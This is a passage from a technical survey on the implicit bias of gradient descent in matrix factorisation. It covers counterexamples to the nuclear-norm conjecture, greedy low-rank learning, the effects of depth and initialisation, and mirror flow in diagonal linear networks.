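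The sign of the product's determinant at the start of training determines which of the two cases occurs. Suppose the factors start out balanced, meaning that the conserved difference between Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ and WⱼWⱼᵀ from the previous section is zero for each neighbouring pair. Each singular value of the product then changes at a rate proportional to a power of its own size, and this power is 1 for two factors and larger for more, as the next section explains. A positive singular value can therefore shrink towards zero but cannot reach it in finite time. The determinant could change sign only by passing through zero, which would require a singular value to reach zero, so it keeps its initial sign.

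Now suppose the determinant is positive, so w·e > b·c, where (w, b) and (c, e) are the rows of the product at some point in training. Training pushes b and c towards 1 and e towards 0, so |w| has to grow to keep the inequality true. If no observed entry is off by more than 0.01, then b and c are at least 0.99 and |e| is at most 0.01, so |w| is greater than 0.99²/0.01, or about 98. If the errors are at most 0.001, |w| is greater than 998.

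Razin and Cohen turn this into bounds that hold at every moment of training, for any depth of at least 2. Let ℓ be the loss, half the sum of the squared errors. For every norm or quasi-norm there are positive constants a and b, which depend only on that norm, such that

‖W‖ ≥ a/√ℓ − b.

For the nuclear norm, a is 0.71 and b is 8. The effective rank is at most about 1 + 10√ℓ, and the distance from W to the nearest matrix of rank 1 is at most 4.25√ℓ. At a loss of one millionth, the nuclear norm is at least 699 and the effective rank is at most 1.01, although a completion with nuclear norm 2 fits the data perfectly. If the loss goes to zero, every norm of W goes to infinity.

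Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss goes to zero covers only the case of two factors whose product starts at α times the identity, with α at most 1. For other depths and starting points, they rely on experiments.

Under the usual random initialisations, the determinant starts out positive with probability exactly one half. If a random matrix has independent, symmetrically distributed entries, reversing the signs in one row reverses the sign of its determinant but leaves the matrix's distribution unchanged, so both signs are equally likely. A smaller initialisation does not change this probability, because multiplying the product by a small positive α preserves the sign of its determinant.

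The theorem does not cover starts with a negative determinant, which are the other half of the cases. All completions have a negative determinant, so the determinant does not prevent these starts from reaching a finite solution, and some reach the one with the smallest norm. For example, if the product of two balanced factors starts at αP, where P has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), then by symmetry it remains a multiple sP. Gradient flow reduces to ds/dt = 2s(1 − s), which takes s to 1, so training ends at w = 0 with a nuclear norm of 2. A start at α times the identity is just as close to zero but sends w to infinity on the same data, so the data and the size of the start are not enough to predict the outcome.

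### Divergence, finite steps and perturbed entries

The conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues applies only if training converges to a limit that fits the data. In the two-by-two problem, training has no finite limit when the determinant starts out positive, so the problem does not strictly contradict the conjecture, as Razin and Cohen acknowledge. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper added that a diverging example is "practically less interesting".

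The second complaint is open to doubt. Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025) report in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* that the bias towards low rank persists in experiments even when the factors grow without bound. The factors develop low-rank structure as they grow and tend to align with certain directions. In classification, too, weights commonly grow without bound while their direction converges.

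Another reviewer of Razin and Cohen's paper noticed that w did not diverge in every plotted run. It seemed to settle at a finite value in all the runs with two factors and in a few of the deeper ones. A negative determinant could not explain this, because Razin and Cohen had redrawn the initial weights until the determinant was positive, which took two attempts on average. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and exactly balanced factors, and a finite step unbalances the factors immediately.

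In an appendix, Razin and Cohen show that with an initial imbalance of size δ, their bounds on the norm and rank hold for a limited time, or until the norm reaches a certain level. As δ shrinks, that level grows only like the cube root of ln(1/δ) with two factors, but like a power of 1/δ with three or more. Two factors therefore need an exponentially smaller imbalance for a comparable guarantee, which fits the observation that w kept growing for much longer in the deeper models. For two-layer models trained in the ordinary way, the two-by-two problem is good evidence that w grows as the loss falls, but poor evidence that it grows indefinitely.

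The conflict also persists if the observed zero is replaced by a small positive number ε. The determinant at a perfect fit is then w·ε − 1, so a training run that keeps the determinant positive can reach a perfect fit only if w is at least 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, w is at least 100 and the nuclear norm at least 100.01, whereas the completion with w = 0.01 has a nuclear norm of 2. For ε = 0.1, the nuclear norm is at least 10.1, whereas the completion with w = 0.1 has a nuclear norm of 2. The conflict disappears at ε = 1, because w = 1 gives both the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm.

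In the general version of this result, Razin and Cohen let the unseen entry w be in any of the four positions, with any nonzero values z and z′ in the two entries next to it and ε in the remaining one. The determinant at initialisation must have the same sign as z·z′ if w is on the diagonal, and the opposite sign otherwise. Every norm then has a lower bound proportional to |z·z′|/(|ε| + √(2ℓ)), minus a constant, where ℓ is the loss. If ε is not zero, the bound stays finite as the loss vanishes, so the norm is only guaranteed to go to infinity when ε is exactly zero. But for any given norm, a small enough ε makes the bound exceed the minimum by any chosen amount.

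The construction extends to larger matrices by adding rows and columns that have a 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so every completion still has determinant −1. In the 100-by-100 version, 9,999 of the 10,000 entries are observed, and training can still drive the last one to infinity. A third reviewer objected that the constants in the bounds depend on the dimension and that nobody had shown the loss would reach zero in large problems. Both objections are fair, and they limit what the two-by-two theorem proves about matrices of realistic size.

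The effect of perturbations on low-rank bias more generally is still being studied. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) examines the conditions on the target's spectrum under which a low-rank phase of training persists after a perturbation of the whole target matrix.

### A counterexample with a finite limit

In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) refute the conjecture with a problem that is symmetric and positive semidefinite, as in the original statement. Training on this problem has a finite limit that fits the data. A reviewer had asked Razin and Cohen for an example of this kind.

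The matrix is four by four, with rows (?, ?, 1, R), (?, ?, R, ?), (1, R, ?, ?) and (R, ?, ?, ?), where the question marks are unseen entries and R is a constant greater than 1. Two of its completions matter here:

- The completion of smallest nuclear norm has R in all four diagonal positions and 1 in the remaining unseen ones. Its rank is 2 and its trace is 4R. No positive semidefinite completion has a smaller trace, because an off-diagonal entry R forces the two matching diagonal entries to add up to at least 2R, and the two observed Rs above the diagonal involve separate pairs of diagonal entries.
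- The rank-1 completion is the product of the column vector (1, R, 1, R) with its own transpose. Its trace is 2R² + 2.

For R = 100, the nuclear norms are 400 and 20,002. Li, Luo and Lyu prove that training reaches the second completion.

The proof starts near zero, where the factor U grows fastest along the top eigenvector of the matrix that has the observed entries in place and zeros elsewhere. This eigenvector has the form (p, q, p, q), so consider a rank-1 matrix built from a vector (x, y, x, y). It fits the data if x² = 1 and xy = R. Gradient flow on such matrices follows the slope of

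½(x² − 1)² + (xy − R)².

The gradient of this function is zero only at (0, 0), (1, R) and (−1, −R). The path descends from (0, 0) and stays bounded, so it must converge to one of the other two points, which both give the same rank-1 matrix.

Li, Luo and Lyu prove that if the rank-1 path ends at a perfect fit, the solution that gradient flow reaches from αX_init converges to the endpoint of that path as α goes to zero, for every full-rank X_init that the conjecture allows. The limit therefore exists and fits every observed entry, but for R = 100 its nuclear norm is 50 times the minimum, so the conjecture is false.

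This is the perturbed two-by-two problem in another form. The top right block of the matrix has rows (1, R) and (R, ?). Dividing it by R gives two entries of 1 and an entry of 1/R diagonally opposite the unseen one, so R = 100 corresponds to ε = 0.01. The nuclear norms 20,002 and 400 are 200 times the earlier 100.01 and 2, because the block's entries are 100 times larger and the block appears twice.

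A pair of separate two-by-two factors fits into the four-by-four problem, where the theorem applies to almost every pair of starting directions, whether the determinant is positive or negative. With ε = 0.01 and two factors, the unseen entry therefore approaches 100 in both cases as α goes to zero. The argument does not cover ε = 0, where the top eigenvalue is no longer unique and the two starts above led to opposite results.

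α must be small enough for growth along the top eigenvector to outpace growth along the second. For R = 100, the corresponding eigenvalues, μ₁ and μ₂, are 100.5 and 99.5. Li, Luo and Lyu estimate that, with two factors, the part of the trained matrix outside its leading rank-1 component is at least of order α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁). The exponent is about 0.01 here, so reducing α by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ would shrink that part only about tenfold. For R = 2 the exponent is 0.39, and reducing α by a factor of a million shrinks it about 220-fold, but the two nuclear norms are then only 10 and 8. With two factors, a counterexample with a larger gap between the nuclear norms is therefore harder to reproduce on a computer.

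For deeper factorisations, with three or more factors started at a multiple of the identity, Li, Luo and Lyu prove under additional technical conditions that training comes within a distance of order α of the rank-1 solution, where α is the initialisation scale. Making α ten times smaller therefore makes the bound ten times tighter.

The four-by-four example settles the exact conjecture but provides little evidence about two-factor models with ordinary initial weights. The experiments with few observed entries remain the better evidence for those models. In a similar experiment by Li, Luo and Lyu, on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 with about a quarter of its entries observed, gradient descent from small initial weights predicted the unseen entries better than the completion with the smallest nuclear norm did.

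### Which versions of the norm account survive

The general claim that a single norm, fixed in advance, describes matrix factorisation on all data is false. The nuclear norm fails on the four-by-four problem, and the same family of problems rules out every other norm and quasi-norm for two factors. As ε shrinks, the trained two-by-two completion contains an entry near 1/ε, so all its norms grow without bound, even though the completion with w = ε would keep every norm bounded.

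Training does not always come within a constant factor of the smallest nuclear norm either. In the four-by-four problem, the ratio of the trained solution's nuclear norm to the minimum is (R² + 1)/(2R), which exceeds any constant for large enough R. Such a bound can hold only for a restricted class of data or at a given initialisation scale. The MovieLens result in the previous section, where the trained solution was about 6% above the minimum, may be an example.

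The theorems for restricted settings still hold. The nuclear norm describes training when the measurements commute and the factors start at a multiple of the identity, and it gives the right answer when there are enough random measurements to identify the matrix. In matrix completion, Bai and colleagues found that many of the cases can be distinguished by the positions of the observed entries. They call a pattern connected if every observed entry can be reached from any other by moving between observed entries in the same row or column. The three observed entries of the two-by-two problem form a connected pattern.

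Bai and colleagues trained two-factor models on every pattern of observed entries in a 3-by-3 matrix. The models found a completion of lowest rank for the connected patterns and failed to do so for the disconnected ones. Three of their examples, including the two-block matrix from the previous section, differ by one entry at a time:

| Observed entries, by row | Pattern | Trained completion |
|---|---|---|
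| (1, 2, ?), (3, ?, ?), (?, ?, 5) | Disconnected | Neither the smallest nuclear norm nor the lowest rank |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (?, ?, 5) | Two complete blocks | Smallest nuclear norm |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (6, ?, 5) | Connected | Lowest rank, but not the smallest nuclear norm |

Razin and Cohen propose rank as a more useful way to think about the bias than a norm. They also tested this idea on tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices. Learning a tensor as a sum of simple products corresponds to training a certain kind of nonlinear network. They used tensors of size 8 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 whose true rank was 1 or 3, with enough terms in the model to represent any tensor of that size. Gradient descent from small initial weights tended towards low-rank solutions, and the tendency was stronger when the initial weights were smaller. This is evidence that the low-rank tendency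 extends beyond linear networks, although there are separate impossibility results for ReLU networks, which a later section covers.

Rank minimisation, however, is no better than nuclear norm minimisation as a universal rule. In the first row of the table, a rank-1 completion exists, but training does not find it. The observed 5 shares no row or column with the other observed entries, so gradient flow splits into two independent systems, one for the 5 and one for the other entries. A rank-1 completion would need the rows and columns of the two groups to be proportional to each other, but neither system receives any gradient from the other that could make them so.

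## Greedy rank growth: following the singular values through training

Neither minimising the nuclear norm nor minimising the rank predicts the trained completion in every problem of the previous section. In the main dynamical account of matrix factorisation, theorists instead use the equations of training to work out when each singular value of the product begins to grow and how large it becomes.

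### How fast each singular value grows

The key equation is easiest to derive for ordinary numbers. Let w be the product of N equal positive numbers, each of size a, and let g be the rate at which the loss falls as w increases. A small change in one factor changes w by a^(N−1) times as much, so gradient flow moves each factor at the rate g·a^(N−1). Together, the N factors move w at the rate N·g·a^(2N−2). Since a is the N-th root of w, this means that

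dw/dt = N·w^(2 − 2/N)·g.

Arora and colleagues prove that the singular values of a matrix product obey the same equation if the factors start out balanced, with Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ for each neighbouring pair. Balanced square factors have the same singular values, much as the N numbers above are equal. Starting every factor at the same multiple of the identity balances them exactly, and starting all the weights near zero does so approximately. For a singular value σᵣ with singular vectors uᵣ and vᵣ, the equation is

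dσᵣ/dt = N·σᵣ^(2 − 2/N)·gᵣ, where gᵣ = −⟨∇ℓ(W), uᵣvᵣᵀ⟩.

Here ℓ is the loss as a function of the product W, and gᵣ is the rate at which the loss falls if σᵣ alone increases. For a given W, the depth N affects only the multiplier N·σᵣ^(2 − 2/N), not gᵣ. This multiplier is larger for singular values that are already large, so they tend to grow faster.

Suppose two singular values, 0.01 and 1, have the same gᵣ. At depth 1 the exponent is 0 and both grow at the same rate. At depth 2 the exponent is 1, so the larger one grows 100 times as fast. At depth 3 the exponent is 4/3 and the ratio of growth rates is about 464. At depth 4 the ratio is 1,000, and it approaches 10,000 as depth increases.

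Predicting an endpoint from this equation also requires knowing how the singular vectors move, because gᵣ depends on them. Arora and colleagues show that the singular vectors are stationary only when they align with those of the gradient. Once they are stationary, the equation can be integrated for simple problems. For example, suppose the only measurement of a two-by-two matrix is w₁₁ + ½·w₂₂, and the product starts at 0.01 times the identity. The singular vectors never move in this problem, and gᵣ is always half as large for the second singular value as for the first. The table gives the second singular value at two moments in training.

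| Depth | When the first reaches 1 | When the first reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.039 |

At depth 3, the second singular value never exceeds 0.08, however large the first becomes. This is consistent with the theorem about commuting measurements, which covers this problem and gives the same limit at every depth from 2 upwards. As the initialisation shrinks to zero, the whole solution moves into w₁₁, which minimises both the nuclear norm and the rank. Depth affects how close training gets to this limit from an initialisation of a given size.

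Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, object that the argument for a gap that widens with depth is not fully formal because it assumes that the singular vectors have already settled. Experiments by Arora and colleagues suggest that this assumption is a reasonable approximation. They tracked the singular values while completing a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,000 entries and while fitting 10,000 MovieLens ratings. At depths 2 and 3, each singular value rose very slowly at first and then quickly, and the change was sharper at depth 3. At depth 2, they also checked the singular vectors, which stayed roughly aligned with those of the gradient for as long as the matrix was changing.

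### One component at a time

If every entry of the target is observed, the equation has an exact solution. Li, Luo and Lyu use this case as a warm-up. Let the target be positive semidefinite with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and let the two-factor product start at α times the identity. The product then keeps the eigenvectors of the target throughout training, and each of its eigenvalues follows its own equation, dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ). The solution is a logistic curve:

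σ(t) = αμ / (α + (μ − α)·e^(−2μt)).

While σ is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2μ, and later it levels off at μ. The exponential growth lasts about ln(1/α)/(2μ), so components with larger eigenvalues appear earlier. With α = 10⁻⁶, a component with μ = 4 appears at about time 1.7 and one with μ = 1 at about time 6.9. At time 4, the first is almost exactly 4 and the second is only 0.003, so the matrix is very nearly rank 1.

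A larger α makes the curves overlap. With α = 0.1, the second component is already 0.31 when the first reaches 3.5. With α = 10⁻⁶, it is 0.00007 at the same stage.

In this example, training reaches the target for every α, so the order of learning doesn't affect the endpoint. The order matters when entries are missing, because training may pass through a low-rank matrix that already fits all the observed entries.

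The logistic solution assumes infinitely small steps. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* uses finite steps and a finite α to compute how long the low-rank phase lasts. The phase of rank L begins when the L largest eigenvalues have nearly converged, and ends when the next one reaches a chosen small fraction of its final size. For two factors, solving the logistic formula for t and dividing by the step size gives the end time. If the eigenvalues are too close together, the next one starts to grow before the earlier ones have converged, and the phase may not occur. An error in the target shifts the start and end of the phase but does not remove it, provided the error is small enough relative to the gap between the eigenvalues.

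### Greedy Low-Rank Learning

With missing entries there is usually no closed-form solution. Li, Luo and Lyu argue that gradient flow from a vanishingly small start nevertheless follows the same path as a simple algorithm, which they call Greedy Low-Rank Learning. They state it for positive semidefinite matrices W = UUᵀ. In matrix completion, it relies on the residual matrix, which has the current error (target minus prediction) in each observed position and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm works as follows:

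1. Start with W = 0 and a factor U that has no columns.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue of the residual matrix. If it is not positive, stop, because no positive semidefinite matrix has a lower loss.
3. Otherwise, add a new column to U, equal to the eigenvector for that eigenvalue multiplied by a small number.
4. Train all the columns of U by gradient descent until the gradient is zero, then return to step 2.

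After r rounds U has r columns, so W has rank at most r. The algorithm allows a higher rank only when training at the current rank has failed to fit the data. In the fully observed example, the first round learns the component with μ = 4 and the second learns the component with μ = 1.

Ordinary gradient flow starts with all the columns of U present, so nothing limits the rank of W. It still resembles the algorithm because, while W is close to zero, the residual matrix stays close to Q, its value at W = 0. The flow is then approximately dU/dt = QU, and the part of U along the i-th eigenvector of Q grows like exp(μᵢt), where μᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue. This is similar to power iteration, which finds a matrix's top eigenvector by repeated multiplication. If U starts small enough, the top direction dominates before W is large enough to change the residual, and W is then almost exactly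 rank 1. Almost all small initialisations therefore lead to the same path.

Li, Luo and Lyu prove this for the first round, assuming that μ₁ is positive and strictly larger than μ₂, and that the starting matrix shrinks to zero while keeping a fixed share of its size in the top direction. Gradient flow then converges to the path of the algorithm's first round, after a time shift to account for the slow start. If that path also stays bounded and ends at a perfect fit, gradient flow ends at the same matrix in the limit, as in the four-by-four counterexample.

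Their theorem for the later rounds has more conditions. Suppose gradient flow comes close to the matrix at the end of round r. It then leaves along the path of round r + 1 if this matrix is a local minimum among matrices of rank at most r, the residual there has a unique largest eigenvalue, and the flow arrives with some component in the direction of the corresponding eigenvector. Li, Luo and Lyu expect these conditions to hold generically but leave the justification to future work. A round that fails to fit the data ends at a saddle of the loss, where gradient flow from a random start almost never stops. Training therefore lingers near one saddle after another, with a higher rank after each escape. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) conjectures a similar pattern for nonlinear networks, which a later section covers.

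To check the equivalence, Li, Luo and Lyu used a 20-by-20 target matrix of rank 3 with about 30% of its entries observed. They ran gradient descent from 20 random starts at each of several initialisation scales, and measured each run's distance from the algorithm's path. The distance shrank as the initialisation scale fell. The algorithm recovered the target in three rounds, and gradient descent from small initialisations passed close to the same intermediate matrices.

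With two factors, convergence to the limit can be slow as the initialisation shrinks. The theorem bounds the distance in the first round by a constant times the size of the initialisation raised to the power γ/(2μ₁ + γ), where γ = μ₁ − μ₂. In the 20-by-20 problem, μ₁ was 6.23 and μ₂ was 5.41, so the power is about 0.06. Making the initialisation 10,000 times smaller improves the bound by a factor of only 1.8. Approximating the limit takes less computation with the algorithm itself, because each round starts exactly in the right direction.

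Retraining every column also seems to matter. Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit, an older greedy method, also adds the top eigenvector of the residual in each round, but keeps the earlier directions fixed and adjusts only their coefficients. In the previous section's comparison with nuclear norm minimisation, Greedy Low-Rank Learning recovered the target fully, while the older method performed poorly.

### Why deeper models can start from larger weights

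With two factors, the second component grows by a large factor while the first is still emerging. If the product starts at α times the identity and the residual is nearly constant, the top component reaches about 1 at time ln(1/α)/(2μ₁). By then the second has grown from α to about α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁), the estimate used in the previous section. For μ₁ = 4, μ₂ = 1 and α = 10⁻⁶, the second component has reached about 0.000032, or 32 times its starting size.

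With N factors, where N is at least 3, the singular-value equation gives a different result. When the top component reaches a size of about 1, the second has grown only to about

α·(1 − μ₂/μ₁)^(−N/(N − 2)).

With the same eigenvalues and α, the second component is 0.0000024 at depth 3, or 2.4 times its starting size. This multiple does not depend on α, so reducing α tenfold also reduces the second component tenfold. At depth 2, the same reduction shrinks it only by a factor of 5.6.

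The multiple can still be large. In the four-by-four problem with R = 100, where μ₂ is 99% of μ₁, it is about a million at depth 3 and 10,000 at depth 4. Deeper models therefore also need a small initialisation when the eigenvalues nearly coincide, though a two-factor model would need a far smaller one.

The order-α guarantee for deeper models from the previous section covers only problems that end after the first round. Li, Luo and Lyu conjecture that later rounds in these models also multiply the error by a constant, but at depth 2 each round raises the error to a power below 1, so the error becomes relatively larger with every increase in rank. In their experiments, models with three or more factors found solutions close to rank 3 from initialisations of around 10⁻³, whereas models with two factors needed much smaller ones. Using more than three factors made little difference, as Arora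 and colleagues had also found.

But deeper models take longer to train. In the example with α = 10⁻⁶, the first component appears at about time 1.7 at depth 2 and at about time 25 at depth 3. The waiting time grows like the logarithm of 1/α at depth 2 and like the cube root of 1/α at depth 3.

### Greedy growth and minimum rank

Rank, like a norm, is a function defined independently of the data, and the previous section showed that training does not always minimise it. Greedy growth does not imply that training minimises rank, because the algorithm follows one path at each rank instead of searching all the matrices of that rank. It can therefore raise the rank even when a lower-rank completion exists.

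Bai and colleagues give the example of a matrix with rows (1, ?, 3), (?, 5, ?) and (3, ?, 9), where ? marks an unseen entry. The matrix has a rank-1 completion, the product of the column vector (1, √5, 3) with its own transpose. The residual matrix at zero has eigenvalues 10, 5 and 0, and its top eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0, 3). The first round of Greedy Low-Rank Learning therefore fits the four corners and leaves the middle row and column at zero. The second round fits the remaining observed entry, the 5 in the centre, with a separate component, so the algorithm ends at a rank-2 matrix with zeros in the unseen positions.

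The first round stops at a point that is not a local minimum among rank-1 matrices. Replacing (1, 0, 3) with (1, δ, 3) for a small δ leaves the corners unchanged and brings the central entry closer to 5. The algorithm doesn't find this improvement because its starting direction has no component along the middle coordinate. The theorem for later rounds requires a local minimum, so it doesn't apply here.

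Gradient descent on two separate factors also does not find the rank-1 completion, and it differs from the greedy algorithm. The equations split into one system for the corners and another for the centre. From a small random start, the rows and columns in the first system align with a unit vector p, and those in the second with a unit vector q. The unseen entry in the first row is then c·√5, where c is the cosine of the angle between p and q. The completion has rank 1 only if c is 1 or −1, which has probability zero because the random starts of the two systems are independent. Bai and colleagues found that the unseen entries varied between random seeds, even when the initial weights were very small.

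All of these completions have the smallest possible nuclear norm, 15. The nuclear norm of a matrix is at least its trace, which the observed diagonal fixes at 15, and the two are equal when the matrix is positive semidefinite, as it is for every c between −1 and 1. Training minimises the nuclear norm here, but this doesn't determine the unseen entries, and neither would any other function of the completion. The data and the scale are the same in every run, so the direction of the initial weights determines which completion training reaches.

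### What connected observations do and do not guarantee

Bai and colleagues use sets of parameters that gradient flow cannot leave to explain why training differs between connected and disconnected patterns of observed entries. Suppose the product is AB, and the rows of A and the columns of B span the same k-dimensional space. Each row of A then moves only along columns of B and vice versa, so both stay in that space and the product's rank stays at most k. A run from small random weights stays close to such a set for a while, then moves away towards the set for rank k + 1. If the pattern is disconnected, each connected group of entries also has smaller sets of its own. These can keep the product at a worse fit than its rank allows, as happens when the corners are learned before the centre in the example above.

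Their conditions for the two outcomes differ in strength. Their nuclear-norm theorem for separate complete blocks depends only on the positions of the observed entries, provided that the trained solution has a limit as the initialisation shrinks to zero and that this limit fits the data.

They prove that training reaches the smallest possible rank if it finds the best fit at every rank along the way. They have not proved that a connected pattern guarantees those best fits, and the evidence that it does comes from experiments. In one, they completed a four-by-four matrix with a single missing entry. The matrix has rank 3 if that entry is 1.2 and rank 4 otherwise. Large initial weights almost always led to rank 4. With smaller initial weights, the fourth singular value was closer to zero. The loss fell in steps, and on each plateau the matrix was very close to the best fit of its rank.

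In another experiment, they drew 100 random 10-by-10 matrices of rank 1 and revealed 19 entries, the number of free parameters in such a matrix. The reconstruction error was consistently small for two connected patterns of observed entries and much larger for a disconnected one. Connectivity can be determined from the observed positions before training, so it allows the kind of advance prediction that a dynamical account needs to make. The prediction applies only when the initial weights are small and the observed values are nonzero, so it does not cover Razin and Cohen's two-by-two problem, where one observed entry is zero.

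With three or more factors, connectivity matters much less. Shin and Yun point out that in a product W₃W₂W₁, every entry of the middle factor W₂ contributes to every entry of the product. Fitting one observed entry therefore changes the predictions for the others, even those that share no row or column with it. They call training decoupled if the observed entries split into groups whose gradients are always perpendicular to each other, and coupled otherwise. If the initial weights are random (Gaussian, for example), training at depth 3 or more is coupled with probability one, whichever entries are observed.

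Their simplest example is a two-by-two matrix with a 1 in each diagonal position and nothing else observed. Earlier simulations in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (2022) had found a strong bias towards rank 1 for deep models in diagonal problems of this kind. Let every factor start with α on the diagonal and α/10 off it. By symmetry, the two diagonal entries of the product stay equal, and each is half the sum of the singular values. Both singular values therefore have the same gᵣ, and the singular-value equation determines where they end:

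- At depth 2, each grows in proportion to its size, so their initial ratio of 121 to 81 never changes. Training ends with singular values of 1.20 and 0.80 for every α, and the unseen entries are 0.20.
- At depth 3, the larger one pulls ahead. With α = 0.1 the final values are 1.955 and 0.045, and the unseen entries are 0.96. With α = 0.01 the smaller singular value is 0.0001 and the unseen entries are almost 1, as in a rank-1 completion.

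The nuclear norm is 2 in all these cases, which is again the minimum. Shin and Yun prove the general version for diagonal blocks of equal positive entries. For their family of starting points, this settles a question that Menon described as open in 2024. The exception is when training starts at a multiple of the identity. The two singular values then start equal and stay equal at every depth, and training ends at the identity matrix, which has rank 2.

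The theorem assumes special starting points, but Shin and Yun also ran 300 trials with Gaussian initial weights. The targets were random rank-1 matrices with only the diagonal observed. Models with two factors typically ended at rank 2 at every initialisation scale, while deeper models tended towards rank 1 as the scale fell. The effect of depth also appeared with noisy or unequal diagonal entries, and with other optimisers such as momentum and Adam.

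### Starting points of ordinary size

Most of these theorems apply in the limit where the initial weights go to zero. Results for initial weights of ordinary size are recent and narrower. Shin and Yun bound the error at a finite initial scale for a two-by-two matrix written as a product of two factors, with only the first column observed. If both observed entries are 1, and the first factor and the first column of the second each start with a norm of 0.1, at most 1.4% of the squared length of each row of the trained first factor lies outside the common direction. The bound assumes training reaches zero loss.

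For deeper products, it is hard to prove even that training from random weights converges. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization*, prove that gradient descent on four layers converges to a global minimum in time polynomial in the size of the problem, under certain conditions on the target and with an added penalty that keeps the layers balanced. Their proof does not establish which of several minima training selects.

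A model can also start with large weights because it has already been trained. Shin and Yun trained models on 2,000 entries of a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5, then added 1,000 more entries and continued training. They compared these pre-trained models with new ones trained on all 3,000 entries. At depth 2, the pre-trained models kept a higher effective rank and reconstructed the matrix less well. Deeper models were much less affected, because the first stage had already given them a low rank. Kleinman and colleagues had reported in 2024 that depth makes the harm from pre-training worse, but they trained for a fixed number of iterations, whereas Shin and Yun trained until the loss fell below a threshold.

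A two-by-two case shows how earlier training can change the solution. A two-factor model that starts at a small multiple of the identity first learns two diagonal entries of 1, and ends at the identity matrix. Training then resumes with a third observed entry, 0.1, in the top right corner. The only rank-1 completion has 10 in the bottom left. Li, Luo and Lyu's theorem implies that a new model would approach that value as its initial weights shrink to zero. Shin and Yun prove that the pretrained model's bottom-left entry stays negative. This model's weights are already large, so it fits the new entry exponentially fast, before its singular values have changed much.

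## Mirror flow: when the path does minimise a fixed function

For some models, theorists can solve the equations of training and show that the endpoint minimises a function that can be written down before training starts. Writing each unknown as a square turns the first section's problem, x1 + 2·x2 = 5, into such a model.

### Squared unknowns

Let x1 = u1² and x2 = u2², and train u1 and u2 by gradient flow on the same loss as before, with both squares starting at a small number α. If r = 5 − x1 − 2·x2 is the current error, the weights follow du1/dt = 2r·u1 and du2/dt = 4r·u2, so

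dx1/dt = 4r·x1 and dx2/dt = 8r·x2.

Each unknown grows in proportion to its own size, and the relative growth rate of x2 is always twice that of x1. When x1 has grown by some factor, x2 has grown by the square of that factor, so x2/α = (x1/α)². Therefore x1 = √(α·x2) throughout training, however the error changes. With α = 10⁻⁶, this curve meets the line of solutions at about (0.0016, 2.4992), close to the solution of smallest ℓ1 norm, (0, 2.5). Gradient descent directly on x1 and x2 ends at (1, 2). The data and the loss are the same in both cases, so the change of parameters alone accounts for the different solution.

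Squares can't represent negative numbers, and this model starts at (α, α) instead of at zero. With α = 100, both unknowns have to shrink, x2 shrinks faster, and training ends at (4.58, 0.21). Theorists therefore usually write xᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and start all the squares at α, so that x starts at zero for every α. As uᵢ² grows, vᵢ² shrinks by the same factor, which gives

x1 = 2α·sinh(s) and x2 = 2α·sinh(2s),

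where s is four times the accumulated error. The table gives the point at which these values satisfy the equation.

| α | Endpoint | ℓ1 norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.999, 2.000) | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| 1 | (0.925, 2.038) | 2.96 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | (0.456, 2.272) | 2.73 | 2.32 |
| 0.01 | (0.155, 2.422) | 2.58 | 2.43 |
| 10⁻⁶ | (0.002, 2.499) | 2.50 | 2.50 |

### Mirror flow and its potential

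These models are called diagonal linear networks. Each input feature passes through its own chain of weights and the network adds up the results, so every layer has a diagonal weight matrix. In the usual two-layer form, xᵢ is a product uᵢ·vᵢ. Pesme and Flammarion (2023) note in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* that, with a suitable initialisation, this form follows the same path as the difference of squares.

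The weights follow gradient flow, but x follows a mirror flow, which is gradient flow measured in the geometry of a strictly convex function R, called the potential:

d/dt ∇R(x) = −∇L(x).

If R is ½‖x‖², then ∇R(x) is x and mirror flow is ordinary gradient flow. For xᵢ = uᵢ², R is ¼·Σ(xᵢ·ln xᵢ − xᵢ), a form of negative entropy. Its gradient has entries ¼·ln xᵢ, so adding a fixed amount to an entry multiplies the corresponding xᵢ by a fixed factor.

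The potential determines the endpoint for any regression problem Ax = b. The gradient of the loss is always a weighted sum of the rows of A, so ∇R(x) can differ from its starting value only by such a sum. Suppose training converges to an interpolating solution x*, and let x′ be any other. The difference x′ − x* is perpendicular to every row of A, and hence to ∇R(x*) − ∇R(x₀), where x₀ is the start. Distance from the start is now measured by the Bregman divergence,

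D(x, x₀) = R(x) − R(x₀) − ⟨∇R(x₀), x − x₀⟩,

which is the gap at x between R and its tangent plane at x₀. Substituting the perpendicularity condition gives

D(x′, x₀) = D(x*, x₀) + D(x′, x*).

The last term is positive because R is strictly convex, so x* has the smallest divergence from the start. With R = ½‖x‖², this is the Pythagoras argument from the first section. If ∇R is zero at the start, the endpoint also minimises R itself.

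Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found the potential for the difference of squares. In terms of the starting value α of each square, it is

Q(x) = α·Σ q(xᵢ/α), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

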